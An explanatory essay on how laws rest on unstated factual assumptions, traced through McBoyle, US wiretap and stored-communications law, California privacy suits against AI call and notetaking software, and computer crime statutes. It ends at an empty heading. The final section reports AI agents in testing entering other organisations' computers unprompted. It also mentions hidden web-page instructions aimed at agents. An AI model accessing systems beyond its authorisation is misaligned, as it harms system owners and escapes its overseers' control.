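# Unstated factual presuppositions in law, and what happens when AI makes them false

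## What is a factual presupposition in a law, and how does it fail?

A factual presupposition is a background fact that must be true for a law to work as intended, but that the law does not state. Lawmakers describe the conduct they want to forbid, allow or tax, and seldom the background facts that make their words fit that conduct. While such a fact holds, nobody has much reason to notice it. But a law can apply for decades, and if the fact stops holding while the text stays the same, the law begins to give results that its makers did not want. This is often what people mean when they complain that the law has fallen behind technology. Within a few years, artificial intelligence has put several such facts in doubt, for instance that the one acting is a person and that a recording shows a real event. The problem is much older than AI, and one of its best-known cases concerns a stolen aeroplane.

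### McBoyle's aeroplane

The National Motor Vehicle Theft Act (U.S. Congress, 1919) made it a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to move a motor vehicle from one state to another "knowing the same to have been stolen". Its definition of "motor vehicle" listed automobiles, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, and ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails".

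A statute's elements are the facts a prosecutor must prove before it applies. Here the prosecutor had to prove that the defendant transported something or caused someone else to transport it, that it was a motor vehicle, that it crossed a border, that it was stolen, and that the defendant knew it was stolen. The last is a mental state requirement, meaning an element about the defendant's mind.

William McBoyle ran a commercial airport at Galena, Illinois. Phillips (1930) set out the government's evidence against him in the federal appeals court ruling *McBoyle v. United States*. In October 1926 McBoyle got his pilot, A. J. Lacey, to steal a Waco aeroplane from a field at Ottawa, Illinois. McBoyle altered the serial number, painted over the alteration, and sent Lacey towards Texas with $150. Lacey got as far as Guymon, Oklahoma. McBoyle then had him fly out a second, honestly owned Waco to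 swap for the stolen one and fool the officers, and Lacey crashed it in Kansas. McBoyle denied nearly all of this and testified that the telegrams between the two men concerned liquor. The jury convicted him, and he received three years in prison and a $2,000 fine.

The only element in doubt was whether an aeroplane was a "motor vehicle". Phillips held that it was. He reasoned that dictionaries defined "vehicle" broadly enough to include a ship, and that an aeroplane, like a truck, carries people and freight under its own power. He also reasoned that Congress had already listed all the known self-propelled vehicles that run on land, so the closing phrase had to cover something more.

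The Supreme Court reversed the conviction the next year. In *McBoyle v. United States*, Holmes (1931) accepted that "vehicle" could include aircraft, and that Congress sometimes used it that way. But in everyday speech the word brings to mind a thing moving on land, and all the listed examples were things of that kind. The phrasing also followed older motor vehicle statutes in Connecticut, Ohio and other states, which rather weakens the argument that Congress must have meant the closing phrase to add something. Holmes added that aeroplanes were well known in 1919, but nobody had mentioned them in the congressional reports or debates.

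The factual presupposition is that thieves who take self-propelled machines across state lines move them over the ground. This is a claim about the world, whereas reading "vehicle" to mean a land vehicle is a claim about English. Congress could leave the presupposition unstated in 1919 because it was presumably close enough to true. McBoyle is a slightly untidy example because airplanes could already fly across state lines when the law was passed. The presupposition failed by 1926 because a man with an airport and a willing pilot had a stolen plane flown from one state to another.

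### What does not count

The term "presupposition" would be useless if it covered everything behind a law. Elements, for example, are not presuppositions. If the car was not stolen, the defendant goes free and the law has worked as intended. But the same fact can be a presupposition in one version of a law and an element in another. According to the revision notes in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the drafters of the later code changed the definition to "designed for running on land but not on rails" to conform with McBoyle. From then on, a prosecutor who relied on that definition had to show that the vehicle was designed to run on land, which the law had previously left unstated.

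Legislative findings differ from unstated presuppositions because the legislature writes them down, so anyone can check whether they still hold. In the Anticounterfeiting Consumer Protection Act of 1996, for example, Congress declared that counterfeiting was connected with organized crime and cost the economy billions of dollars. Like unstated presuppositions, these findings are facts behind the law that prosecutors don't have to prove.

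Laws also rest on predictions, which differ from presuppositions. A presupposition concerns the conditions under which a law's words fit the conduct, whereas a prediction concerns what will follow if they do. For example, one stated aim of a 1984 Act on car theft was to encourage lower premiums for theft insurance. Had premiums risen, the Act would have disappointed its sponsors, but its words would still have picked out car thieves and traffickers. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since someone can always describe a hoped-for effect as part of how the law was "meant to work".

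The term "presupposition" comes from the philosophy of language. Bertrand Russell held that "The King of France is bald" is false if France has no king. According to PhilPapers' *Presuppositional account of descriptions*, P. F. Strawson held that the sentence presupposes, rather than asserts, that there is a king, and that without one it is neither true nor false. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, gives the example "Kepler died in misery", which presupposes that Kepler existed. Speakers also don't want or deny what they presuppose. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, gives the example of hoping that you will collect your guru from the airport, which is not hoping that you have a guru. Likewise, when Congress forbade the transport of stolen motor vehicles, it took for granted that thieves would stay on the ground, without asserting or requiring it.

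The analogy with ordinary language ends there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes presupposition as information that speakers mark linguistically as taken for granted, and anyone who knows English can tell that "The King of France" presupposes a king. But nothing in the wording of the 1919 Act marks its presupposition that thieves move stolen vehicles over the ground. A reader has to know what the Act was for, and something about aeroplanes, to find it.

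The consequences of failure also differ. Strawson's sentence loses its truth value when its presupposition fails, but courts can still apply a statute. The court still had to decide whether McBoyle was guilty, and the statute still covered car thieves. The closer parallel is with sentences that are awkward for Strawson, such as "The King of France is sitting in that chair", which many people would call false although there is no king. A legal presupposition can also be mostly true, or true only because something is expensive, and neither has a counterpart in the king example.

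### Three ways to fail

A gap is a failure in which a law's words don't cover conduct it was meant to reach. For example, a town might forbid anyone to paste, nail or tie an advertisement to a public building. A furniture shop could then project a forty-foot image of a sofa onto the town hall every night without breaking the bylaw, because projecting an image isn't pasting, nailing or tying. The bylaw would work only as long as advertisements had to be physically attached to a wall.

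A rule overreaches when its words cover conduct nobody meant to forbid. Suppose an examination board bans any device that can record sound, to stop candidates from smuggling questions out. Ten years later, most hearing aids can record, so a deaf candidate who wears one to hear the invigilator breaks the rule.

The remaining kind, the lost constraint, is harder to see. The words of the law still apply, but a cost or difficulty that kept conduct rare has gone. Suppose a lakeside village lets every resident keep whatever they catch with a rod, because hardly anyone catches more than a few fish in a day. Cheap sonar then shows every angler where the fish are, and within two summers they have emptied the lake without breaking the rule. The legal scholar Harry Surden uses the term "latent structural constraint" for a limit like this, which comes from the state of technology rather than from a rule.

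Barbed wire had a similar effect in the United States. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, recounts how some state legislatures, wanting to keep the range open for cattle, let landowners recover for damage by stray animals only if they had put up a proper fence. This favoured drovers as long as fencing a large tract was expensive. Barbed wire made fencing cheap, farmers put up fences, and the statutes no longer kept the range open.

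### A test

We can check whether a law rests on a given fact by imagining that only that fact changes, while the text stays the same, and asking whether the result would depart from the law's purpose.

In *Brooks v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court explained the purpose of the 1919 Act by pointing to the speed of the automobile and how easily it let criminals avoid capture. If Lacey had driven a stolen truck from Ottawa to Guymon, both men would have been guilty. If he flies instead, he escapes faster than any truck could carry him, which is what worried the Court, yet on Holmes's reading neither man has broken the Act. The Act therefore fails to cover a case that falls within its purpose.

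A driver who does not know that the truck is stolen is not guilty, but the law has not failed, because Congress wrote a knowledge requirement into the section. The Act also expressly excludes stolen locomotives. Congress chose both limits, but it only assumed that vehicles travel on the ground.

The test has two weaknesses, and the worse one is the word "purpose". A rule usually serves several purposes. Bennett Moses observes that someone who bans vehicles from a park may want less noise, happier visitors, a cleaner environment and re-election, and that the rule will fit some of these better than others. If the purpose of the 1919 Act was to protect car owners, McBoyle's flight does not depart from it. Congress later extended the Act to aircraft in *An Act To amend the Act of October 29, 1919* (1945), which defined them as any contrivance for flight "now known or hereafter invented". It added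 vessels only in 2006, although Phillips had counted a motorboat as a vehicle in 1930. Still, what Congress wanted in 1945 is only indirect evidence of what a different set of members wanted in 1919.

The other weakness is that the test covers only the facts that somebody thinks of changing. Every law rests on countless facts, most of which will never fail, so whoever applies the test has to guess which ones could.

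### Open texture and Bennett Moses's list

Legal philosophers discussed cases like McBoyle's well before anyone worried about software. H. L. A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), argued that any general term has plain cases and doubtful ones. A motor car is certainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, aeroplanes or roller skates are. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the example from McBoyle. Hart called this uncertainty the open texture of rules, and traced it to two handicaps of lawmakers, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim".

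The test is hard to apply when a law's aim is unsettled. Hart imagines a child's electric toy car in the park. The people who wrote the rule had decided that quiet mattered more than motor cars, but they had not chosen between quiet and children's play because the question had not come up. In a case nobody foresaw, then, there may be no settled purpose for the result to depart from, and whoever decides the case is partly making the purpose up. That seems right, and it means that some alleged presupposition failures are really new questions. Others are not, because nobody needs to invent a purpose to see that Congress did not want to favour people who steal aircraft over people who steal cars.

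Hart's phrase "open texture" goes back to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who meant something stronger by it. Waismann held that no definition of an everyday concept can rule out all future doubt. For example, if a finch spontaneously exploded, we might doubt whether it was a finch at all. Ogleznev (2023), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, goes further and argues that the obstacle lies in the nature of concepts themselves, not only in what the future may bring. Bennett Moses concludes that a careful drafter can reduce Hart's kind of doubt by defining "vehicle" at greater length but cannot remove Waismann's, so lawmakers are not to blame for it. This contrast is a little too sharp, since Hart himself traces the problem to our inability to anticipate the future.

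Open texture is about doubt over words, but a presupposition can fail when the words are clear. The hearing aid that records is plainly a recording device, and the angler with sonar is plainly fishing with a rod, so even perfectly precise wording would not have helped either rule.

Bennett Moses's own list is closer to the mark. She sorts the legal problems that follow technical change into four groups:

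- a new activity may need special laws of its own;
- it may be uncertain how existing rules apply;
- existing rules may include too much or too little;
- existing rules may be obsolete.

Her hypothetical hover car, which is noisy and dirty but flies above the park, illustrates a gap, while her bubble car, which is silent and harmless but still a vehicle, illustrates overreach. Lost constraints fall mostly under obsolescence, where she includes both rules whose justifying facts have changed and rules that have become too costly to enforce. She also writes that rule-makers work with "explicit and implicit assumptions as to what is possible", which is very close to the idea of a factual presupposition.

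The idea of a factual presupposition adds a common cause for several of her groups, and a place to look before problems arise. Her list is a reminder that technology also causes legal problems when no presupposition fails. The first railways, for example, needed safety laws because they were dangerous, whatever older laws had presupposed. On the question of blame, she also points out that a legislature that accepts a crude rule for the sake of simplicity has chosen the resulting misfits, whereas nobody chose those created by technical change.

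### Text, purpose and doubt

Whether a failed presupposition does any damage depends partly on how judges read. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller thought one could not know whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. A judge who reads by text keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words even when the outcome looks silly. A judge who reads by purpose lets the aim of the rule widen or narrow the words, and so can let in both the memorial and the hearing aid.

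In McBoyle, Phillips and Holmes both argued from the meaning of "vehicle", so the case does not simply set the law's wording against its purpose. Holmes conceded that a similar policy might seem to apply to aircraft, and that Congress would very likely have used broader words if it had thought of them. But he refused to act on either point, because people are entitled to fair warning, in language they can understand, of what the criminal law forbids, even if few thieves read it first.

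Under the wider principle, called strict construction or the rule of lenity, doubt in a criminal statute favours the defendant. A federal trial court applied it in *United States v. Peoples* (1943), citing McBoyle, when it declined to read "vessel" in another criminal law as including aircraft. The principle affects the three kinds of failure differently. In criminal law it tends to keep gaps open until a legislature closes them. It gives little help against overreach, because it applies only when the wording is in doubt, and words that cover too much are often clear. It has no bearing on lost constraints.

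Judges have more freedom to change rules outside criminal law. Under an old rule of evidence, courts admitted business records only if they were the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their records, so a printout made for trial failed this test. Bennett Moses reports that many courts changed the rule and admitted the printouts.

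## How did wiretap law fail, and how was it repaired?

American judges and legislators have repaired the law on secret listening several times since 1928, and most of the repairs assumed some new fact about technology. The law has aimed fairly consistently to keep outsiders from secretly overhearing private conversations, while letting the police do so under supervision. The technology has changed from a wire clipped to a telephone line in Seattle to software that joins video meetings.

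### Searching without going in

The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. When the states ratified it in 1791, an officer who wanted to know what people were saying in a house had to go in or stand close enough to hear.

Roy Olmstead ran a large liquor-smuggling business in Seattle during Prohibition. Federal agents tapped his office line from the building's basement and his and his associates' home lines from the street, and listened for months without trespassing on anyone's property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the agents had not conducted a search, because they had not entered the defendants' property, or a seizure, because they had only listened. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, predicted that the government would find even subtler ways to get at private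 papers.

The Court's reading of the Fourth Amendment presupposed that searching a house means going into it. The Amendment does not mention entry, and the telephone had already made the presupposition false. If the agents had hidden in Olmstead's office and heard the same calls, the Court would have found a search.

Congress made a partial repair in section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, which forbade anyone to intercept a wire or radio message and divulge it without the sender's permission. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court applied this to federal agents and kept their wiretap evidence out of court. But section 605 did not cover listening to someone speak in a room. In *Goldman v. United States* (1942), agents had pressed a listening device against an office wall and heard the man next door talking into his telephone. The Court found no interception, because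 the device had picked up his voice in the room, and no search, because the agents had not entered the room. In 1961, however, the Court ruled against police who had pushed a spike microphone through a party wall until it touched a heating duct, so the constitutionality of eavesdropping could depend on a few inches of physical intrusion.

The Court gave up the entry requirement in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles, where Charles Katz was phoning in bets. The Court held that this was a search, whether or not the device went through the wall of the booth. Under the test in Justice Harlan's concurrence, which courts have used since, a person is protected if they expected privacy and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. This was a much better repair than section 605, but it makes protection depend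 on what people can reasonably expect, which technology also changes.

### Aural acquisition

Katz had indicated that a warrant could make electronic listening lawful, and the next year Congress set out a procedure in Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968. Before issuing an order, a judge had to find that ordinary methods of investigation had failed or were unlikely to work. The order had to describe the kind of communication and the offence, and it lapsed after thirty days unless renewed. Agents had to avoid recording irrelevant conversations as far as they could.

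These rules applied only to the "interception" of a wire or oral communication, which Congress defined as "the aural acquisition of the contents" by means of a device. "Aural" means by ear, so Title III presupposed that whoever intercepts a communication listens to it. That was true of nearly every conversation Congress had in mind. But as with McBoyle's aeroplane, it was not quite true even when Congress passed the law in 1968, since some computers already exchanged data by telephone.

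The first notable case concerned dialled numbers. In 1976 the FBI was investigating a gambling business in New York and got a court order to put pen registers on two telephones there. A pen register records the numbers dialled, but not the conversation. The telephone company showed the agents which wires to use but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to connect the devices out of sight, arguing that only a Title III order could compel it to. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because pen registers detect changes in voltage and display the result visually, so they acquire nothing aurally. They don't acquire "contents" either, since they don't even reveal whether anyone answered.

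Congress left pen registers out on purpose, much as it left locomotives out of the motor vehicle law, so their omission was not a failed presupposition. The Senate's report on the 1968 bill had said that police could go on using pen registers. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover dialled numbers either, because callers hand them over to the telephone company. This reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, became important again once people's letters also passed through a company's computers.

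Computer text is a different matter. Bertram Seidlitz resigned in June 1975 as head of security at a computer centre in Rockville, Maryland, which a contractor ran for the Federal Energy Administration. *United States v. Seidlitz* (Field, 1978) recounts that in December an employee checked who was using the computer's text editor, WYLBUR, and saw the initials of his supervisor, who was standing nearby and not using it. The contractor then switched on a feature called the Milten Spy, which recorded what the intruder typed and what the computer was about to send back. The intruder was downloading WYLBUR's source code. Telephone traces led to Seidlitz's office and later to his home. At the office, the FBI found the code on some 40 rolls of computer paper.

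Seidlitz appealed against his conviction for wire fraud, arguing that the Spy had illegally intercepted his communications. The appeals court gave three reasons for rejecting this:

- the Spy did not rely on sound, so it acquired nothing aurally;
- it copied the computer's replies before they reached the telephone line, so they were not yet wire communications;
- the contractor was in effect a party to the exchange, and Title III lets a party record.

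The last reason would probably have been enough, and it makes the decision look harmless. But the first reason has no such limit. It left a large gap in the law, because a stranger who tapped the line between a government office and the Rockville computer, and printed out everything that passed, would have intercepted nothing. Field conceded that the legislative history did not explain what Congress meant by "aural" or why it had used the word, but he presumed that Congress had meant it to narrow the law. He may have been right, but wanting to exclude pen registers is not a reason to exclude text.

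The third case, decided in 1984, concerned the FALN, a secret group seeking independence for Puerto Rico that had bombed buildings in New York, Chicago and Washington and killed several people. The FBI found two apartments in Chicago that the group used as safe houses. It expected members to play the radio over their conversations, talk in code and assemble bombs in silence, so it asked a judge for permission to install cameras as well as microphones. The cameras showed two of the defendants making bombs. The trial judge ruled that nothing in the law authorised the filming and excluded all 130 hours of videotape.

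Posner (1984), in *United States v. Torres*, reversed that order. He agreed that Title III did not cover silent video, since a man silently making a bomb is not communicating and a silent camera records no sound. He thought Congress had probably not mentioned television because the cameras of 1968 were "too bulky and noisy" to use in secret. This is an unusually plain judicial statement of a failed factual presupposition. Posner still concluded that courts could authorize secret filming under their general power to issue search warrants, rather than inferring that Congress had forbidden what it never considered. If courts could not issue a warrant for a camera, he reasoned, the FBI might claim an emergency and film without one.

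The Fourth Amendment still applied, so Posner took the four Title III requirements that limit how much a wiretap picks up and made them the constitutional minimum for video. He refused to apply the rest of Title III, because "judges are not authorized to amend statutes even to bring them up to date." Judge Cudahy agreed with the result but would have applied the statute itself to cameras. He quoted an article in which Posner had written that judges should imagine how legislators would have wanted a law to apply to situations they did not foresee. The criticism is fair, though the statute's word "aural" is hard to read as covering video.

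A narrow reading freed the defendant in McBoyle but helped the prosecution in Seidlitz and Torres, where the defendants relied on the wiretap statute for protection. Holmes's argument about fair warning does not apply to those two cases, because people do not need warning of a rule that requires the police to get a warrant.

### The 1986 Act and old mail

Congress closed the gap for text in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. It changed "aural acquisition" to "aural or other acquisition" and added electronic communications to the wire and oral communications already covered. It left out silent video, which Title III still does not cover. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, points out that electronic communications still lack some protections that voice has, such as the limits on which crimes can justify an interception and the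 rule that keeps unlawfully intercepted material out of court.

The Act also distinguished between intercepting a message in transit and taking it from storage, and set weaker rules for storage. In 1990 the Secret Service seized a computer on which a Texas games publisher ran an electronic bulletin board, with private mail on it that the recipients had not yet read. In *Steve Jackson Games v. U.S. Secret Service* (1994), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, decided that the agents had not intercepted the mail because they had not acquired it during transmission. The distinction hardly matters for telephone calls, which are stored only if someone records them, but it matters a great deal for email, because a message spends a second or so in transit and may spend years in storage.

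The Stored Communications Act, the part of the 1986 Act that covers stored messages, required a warrant for mail that a provider had held for 180 days or less. For older mail, investigators could use a subpoena or a court order, which are easier to get because they do not require probable cause. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), users then dialled up and downloaded their messages to their own computers. The House committee behind the bill compared older mail still on the provider's machine to a business record in somebody else's files. The rule made some sense at the time, because storage was expensive and a message left there for half a year probably mattered to nobody.

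When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it gave each user a gigabyte of storage and advertised that nobody would need to delete mail again. The 180-day rule had not changed, but it now reached years of people's correspondence. This is a lost constraint, because the price of disk space had limited the rule's effect. Brookings reports that the drafters tried to allow for technical change and expected the Act to last ten years, or perhaps twenty, before it needed updating.

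Steven Warshak sold a herbal supplement, and the government prosecuted him for fraud. Investigators got about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider with a subpoena and a court order but no warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for four states, held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. It reasoned that email serves the same purpose as letters and telephone calls, in which people keep their right to privacy even though the post office could open the envelope and the telephone company could listen in. It therefore held the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed the government to get such emails without a warrant. The court still let the prosecution keep Warshak's emails because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith.

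*Warshak* thus used constitutional law, which had itself needed repair in 1967, to repair the statute, but only partly. The decision binds lower federal courts only in the Sixth Circuit, and the 180-day rule remains in the U.S. Code. McCutcheon (2024) calls the rule neither principled nor constitutional, and argues that *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for a phone's location history, removed its remaining justification. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to amend the law (Just Security, *ECPA Reform*), but the Senate did not pass the bill.

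Pell and Salgado (2026) found the rule still in force when they wrote *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* for a Lawfare series on the Act's fortieth anniversary. They propose requiring a warrant for all content, whatever its age. They note that, under some readings, the Act also lets the government obtain messages without a warrant once the user has opened them. Brookings counts OpenAI among the providers the 1986 Act governs, so the same question now arises for old chatbot conversations.

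### Tape recorder or eavesdropper?

California has had its own wiretap law, the Invasion of Privacy Act, since 1967. Section 631 forbids tapping a telephone line, and forbids reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties. Section 632 forbids recording or eavesdropping on a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents. Under federal law, one party's consent is enough unless that party means to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Plaintiffs can claim $5,000 for each violation of the California Act, which helps explain why lawyers keep finding new uses for it.

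Section 631 applies to people outside the conversation. The exception for parties goes back to *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), in which a man had taped his own telephone call. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping*, the court reasoned that only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation. Ten years later, the California Supreme Court let a man sue a lawyer who had listened on an extension at the request of the man's wife. The two cases are reasonably consistent, because a tape recorder is a tool of the person who switches it on, while a lawyer on an extension is another person with his own purposes.

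Wiretap law assumes that whatever listens to a call is either a person or a mere instrument. Software that a vendor runs on its own servers resembles both. It is an instrument of the company that pays for it, but the vendor, like a person listening in, may also use the content of the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its products.

Google sells call centres an AI system that talks to callers, transcribes what they say and assists the human agents. In the Northern District of California's *Ambriz v. Google*, Misael Ambriz complained that Google had used it to wiretap his call to Verizon's customer service. The judge dismissed his first complaint but allowed an amended one to proceed in February 2025. Google argued that it had only supplied its clients with a tool. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* sets out the two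 tests that judges had been using. Under the extension test, a vendor counts as an outsider only if it uses the data for its own purposes, while under the capability test it is enough that the vendor could do so. The judge in *Ambriz* chose the capability test, following an earlier case about website software, partly because section 631 does not generally require an eavesdropper to use what it learns. One of the section's clauses separately forbids such use, and that clause would be largely redundant if every violation already required it.

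The capability test seems right as a reading of the text. It is also practical, because callers can seldom find out what a vendor does with recordings before they sue. But almost any company that processes speech on its own machines could reuse it, so the test could treat ordinary suppliers of telephone software as eavesdroppers. Section 631 also creates a crime, and it is uncomfortable to make guilt depend on what a defendant might have done. The extension test is too narrow, since it lets a stranger receive every word as long as the stranger does nothing with it. The judge's choice of test therefore decides whether the old law has a gap or overreaches.

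Other trial judges have since faced the same question. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston applied the capability test to ConverseNow, whose assistant takes phone orders for Domino's. According to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), the plaintiff said she thought she was giving her order and card number to a Domino's employee. In November 2025, a judge in San Diego refused to treat the call-analysis company Invoca as merely an extension of its client, Holland & Knight (2026) reports.

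The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above these judges, has been less receptive to such claims, though on a slightly different question. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), it rejected a suit over the chat box on a shoe company's website. The plaintiff had no proof that the vendor had read, or tried to read, her messages, only that it could have (Fisher Phillips, *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*). Ambriz concerned what Google could do with calls that its system had allegedly already listened to. The Gutierrez ruling is not precedent. In a separate opinion, Judge Bybee used the Act's history to argue that its ban on wiretapping concerns telephones and does not extend to the internet (Mayer Brown, 2025).

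AI notetakers, which join a video meeting and write a transcript, raise the question more sharply because they record several people, only one of whom may have invited the software. In 2025 several people sued Otter.ai, saying its notetaker had recorded them without consent and the company had used the recordings to train its models. Otter replied that it merely served the account holder. On 13 August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping claims proceed and dismissed the computer-hacking claims, with permission to amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

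Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) makes clear that the judge decided only that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, and that nobody has yet proved what Otter did with the recordings. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by reporting the allegation as a finding. The case also does not settle which test is right, since a vendor that really trained its models on the meetings would fail both. It is evidence against the prediction in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that such suits would fail because the mere ability to misuse data is not a concrete injury. Judge Lee found a plausible injury in the recording, transcription and retention themselves.

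A New Jersey lawsuit illustrates how poorly "tool of one party" describes these products. According to Clifford Chance, an engineering company dismissed Lindsay Waninger in a remote meeting in February 2025 while the notetaker Fireflies.ai was transcribing. Her colleagues kept talking after she left, and the software kept transcribing. It then sent her the transcript, in which one of them hoped that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She is now suing for sex discrimination. It is hard to say whose tool the notetaker was by the end of the meeting, regardless of who had switched it on.

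Otter appears on the list of participants, but Granola, another notetaker, records from the user's own computer. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes a suit filed in July by a woman who had never used Granola but says it recorded her in someone else's meeting. Her complaint quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

California has already repaired its Act once for new telephones. Section 632.7, added in the early 1990s, forbids recording cellular and cordless calls without consent, whether or not they are confidential, but it covers only calls between cellular, cordless or landline telephones. Many call-centre workers now answer through a computer on the internet, which is not on that list. In mid-2026 a federal judge ruled for Papa John's and its call-centre contractor in a call-recording case under the Act. Loeb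 & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) advises other companies hoping to use the decision to check that their own call centres contain no landlines or cellular hardware, which suggests that the list decided the case. A suit filed that July against SoundHound, whose AI answers the telephone for restaurants, relies on the same section. If other judges read the list as strictly, the plaintiff may have to show that SoundHound's servers count as one of the listed kinds of telephone.

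## What happens to computer crime law when the intruder is an AI agent?

Under wiretap law, it is hard to decide whether software that listens is an outsider or somebody's tool. Hacking law now raises a similar problem with software that breaks in. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as using websites or running code, with little step-by-step direction. In July 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. Legislators passed the American and British hacking statutes because the law of theft and forgery had failed to cover computer intruders, and those statutes punish a person who means to get in.

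### Stealing time and forging passwords

Larceny, the common-law crime of theft, means taking and carrying away someone else's goods. In the 1970s Charles Lund, a doctoral student in statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, used the university's computer for his dissertation without the account his department should have arranged. Witnesses' estimates of the computer time's value ranged from $5,000 to more than $26,000, though faculty members testified that he would probably have got it free if he had asked. The trial court convicted him of grand larceny, but the Supreme Court of Virginia reversed the conviction in *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977) because computer time is not goods and nobody can carry it away. Lund had carried away his printouts, but the court found they had no value to the university except as scrap paper.

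Larceny law presupposed that anything worth stealing is an object. This was never quite true, since people could always cheat others out of labour or a ride, but it was close enough until computer time became worth thousands of dollars. Virginia's legislature responded by declaring computer time to be property that a person could steal.

British prosecutors tried using forgery law instead. In the mid-1980s Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used other people's passwords, including an engineer's, which was 1234, to explore Prestel, a British Telecom service that sent pages of information to subscribers over the telephone. They got into Prince Philip's mailbox. A jury convicted them under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 of making a "false instrument", which the Act defined to include a disc, tape or other device that stores information. The prosecution had difficulty identifying the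 instrument, and settled on the part of Prestel's memory that held each password for an instant while the computer checked it.

In *R v Gold and Schifreen*, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. Lord Lane called the case a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act that did not fit them, and added that getting into a databank by a trick was not a crime unless Parliament made it one. The House of Lords agreed in 1988, because recording and storing imply something more lasting than an instant. Parliament then passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function, with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence requires no object or instrument, only an act and a state of mind, and it assumes that both come from the same person.

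### What the American statute requires

Congress passed its first computer crime law in 1984 and widened it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. The Act now protects practically any computer connected to the internet, and the same provisions support both prosecutions and private lawsuits. Four of its offences matter here:

- section 1030(a)(2) covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and so obtains information;
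- section 1030(a)(5)(A) covers someone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and so intentionally causes damage;
- section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and so recklessly causes damage;
- section 1030(a)(5)(C) covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and so causes damage and loss, whether or not they foresaw it.

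Every offence on this list requires intent, and for three of them the access itself must be intentional. The 1984 version of the law said "knowingly". In 1986 Congress changed this to "intentionally" for several offences, because it wanted to cover people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files but not those who did so by accident.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the government had to prove a defendant intended the unauthorized access, but not the harm. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program in November 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security and had tried to make the program hard to notice. But he misjudged how often it would copy itself onto the same machine, and it crashed computers at universities, military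 sites and medical research centres. The court reasoned that Congress had put a mental state requirement before both the access and the harm in 1984, but kept only the one before the access in the 1986 provision. Morris argued that he had merely exceeded his authorization, since he had accounts on some of the connected machines. The court rejected this because he had designed the program to spread to machines on which he had none.

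The other disputed element is authorization. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded authorized access. It read the statute to cover people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not people who use parts open to them for a bad reason. The majority feared that a broader reading would make criminals of millions of people who break an employer's computer policy or a website's terms of service.

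Van Buren makes the law easier to apply when a computer clearly separates what a user can reach from what they can't. An AI model complicates this because a person can change what it does by talking to it. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Ryan Calo and colleagues, 2018) discusses an early version of the problem, in which stickers on a stop sign make a driverless car's software misread it. Whoever puts up the stickers has interfered with a computer, but it is strange to say that they entered one. The same goes for someone who hides instructions in a web page that another person's agent will read. If fooling a model counts as access, a protester who paints their face to defeat a recognition camera may be a hacker. If it doesn't, section 1030(a)(2) does not cover the easiest attacks on models. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not require access and may cover some of these attacks, but only where the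 attacker meant to cause damage.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

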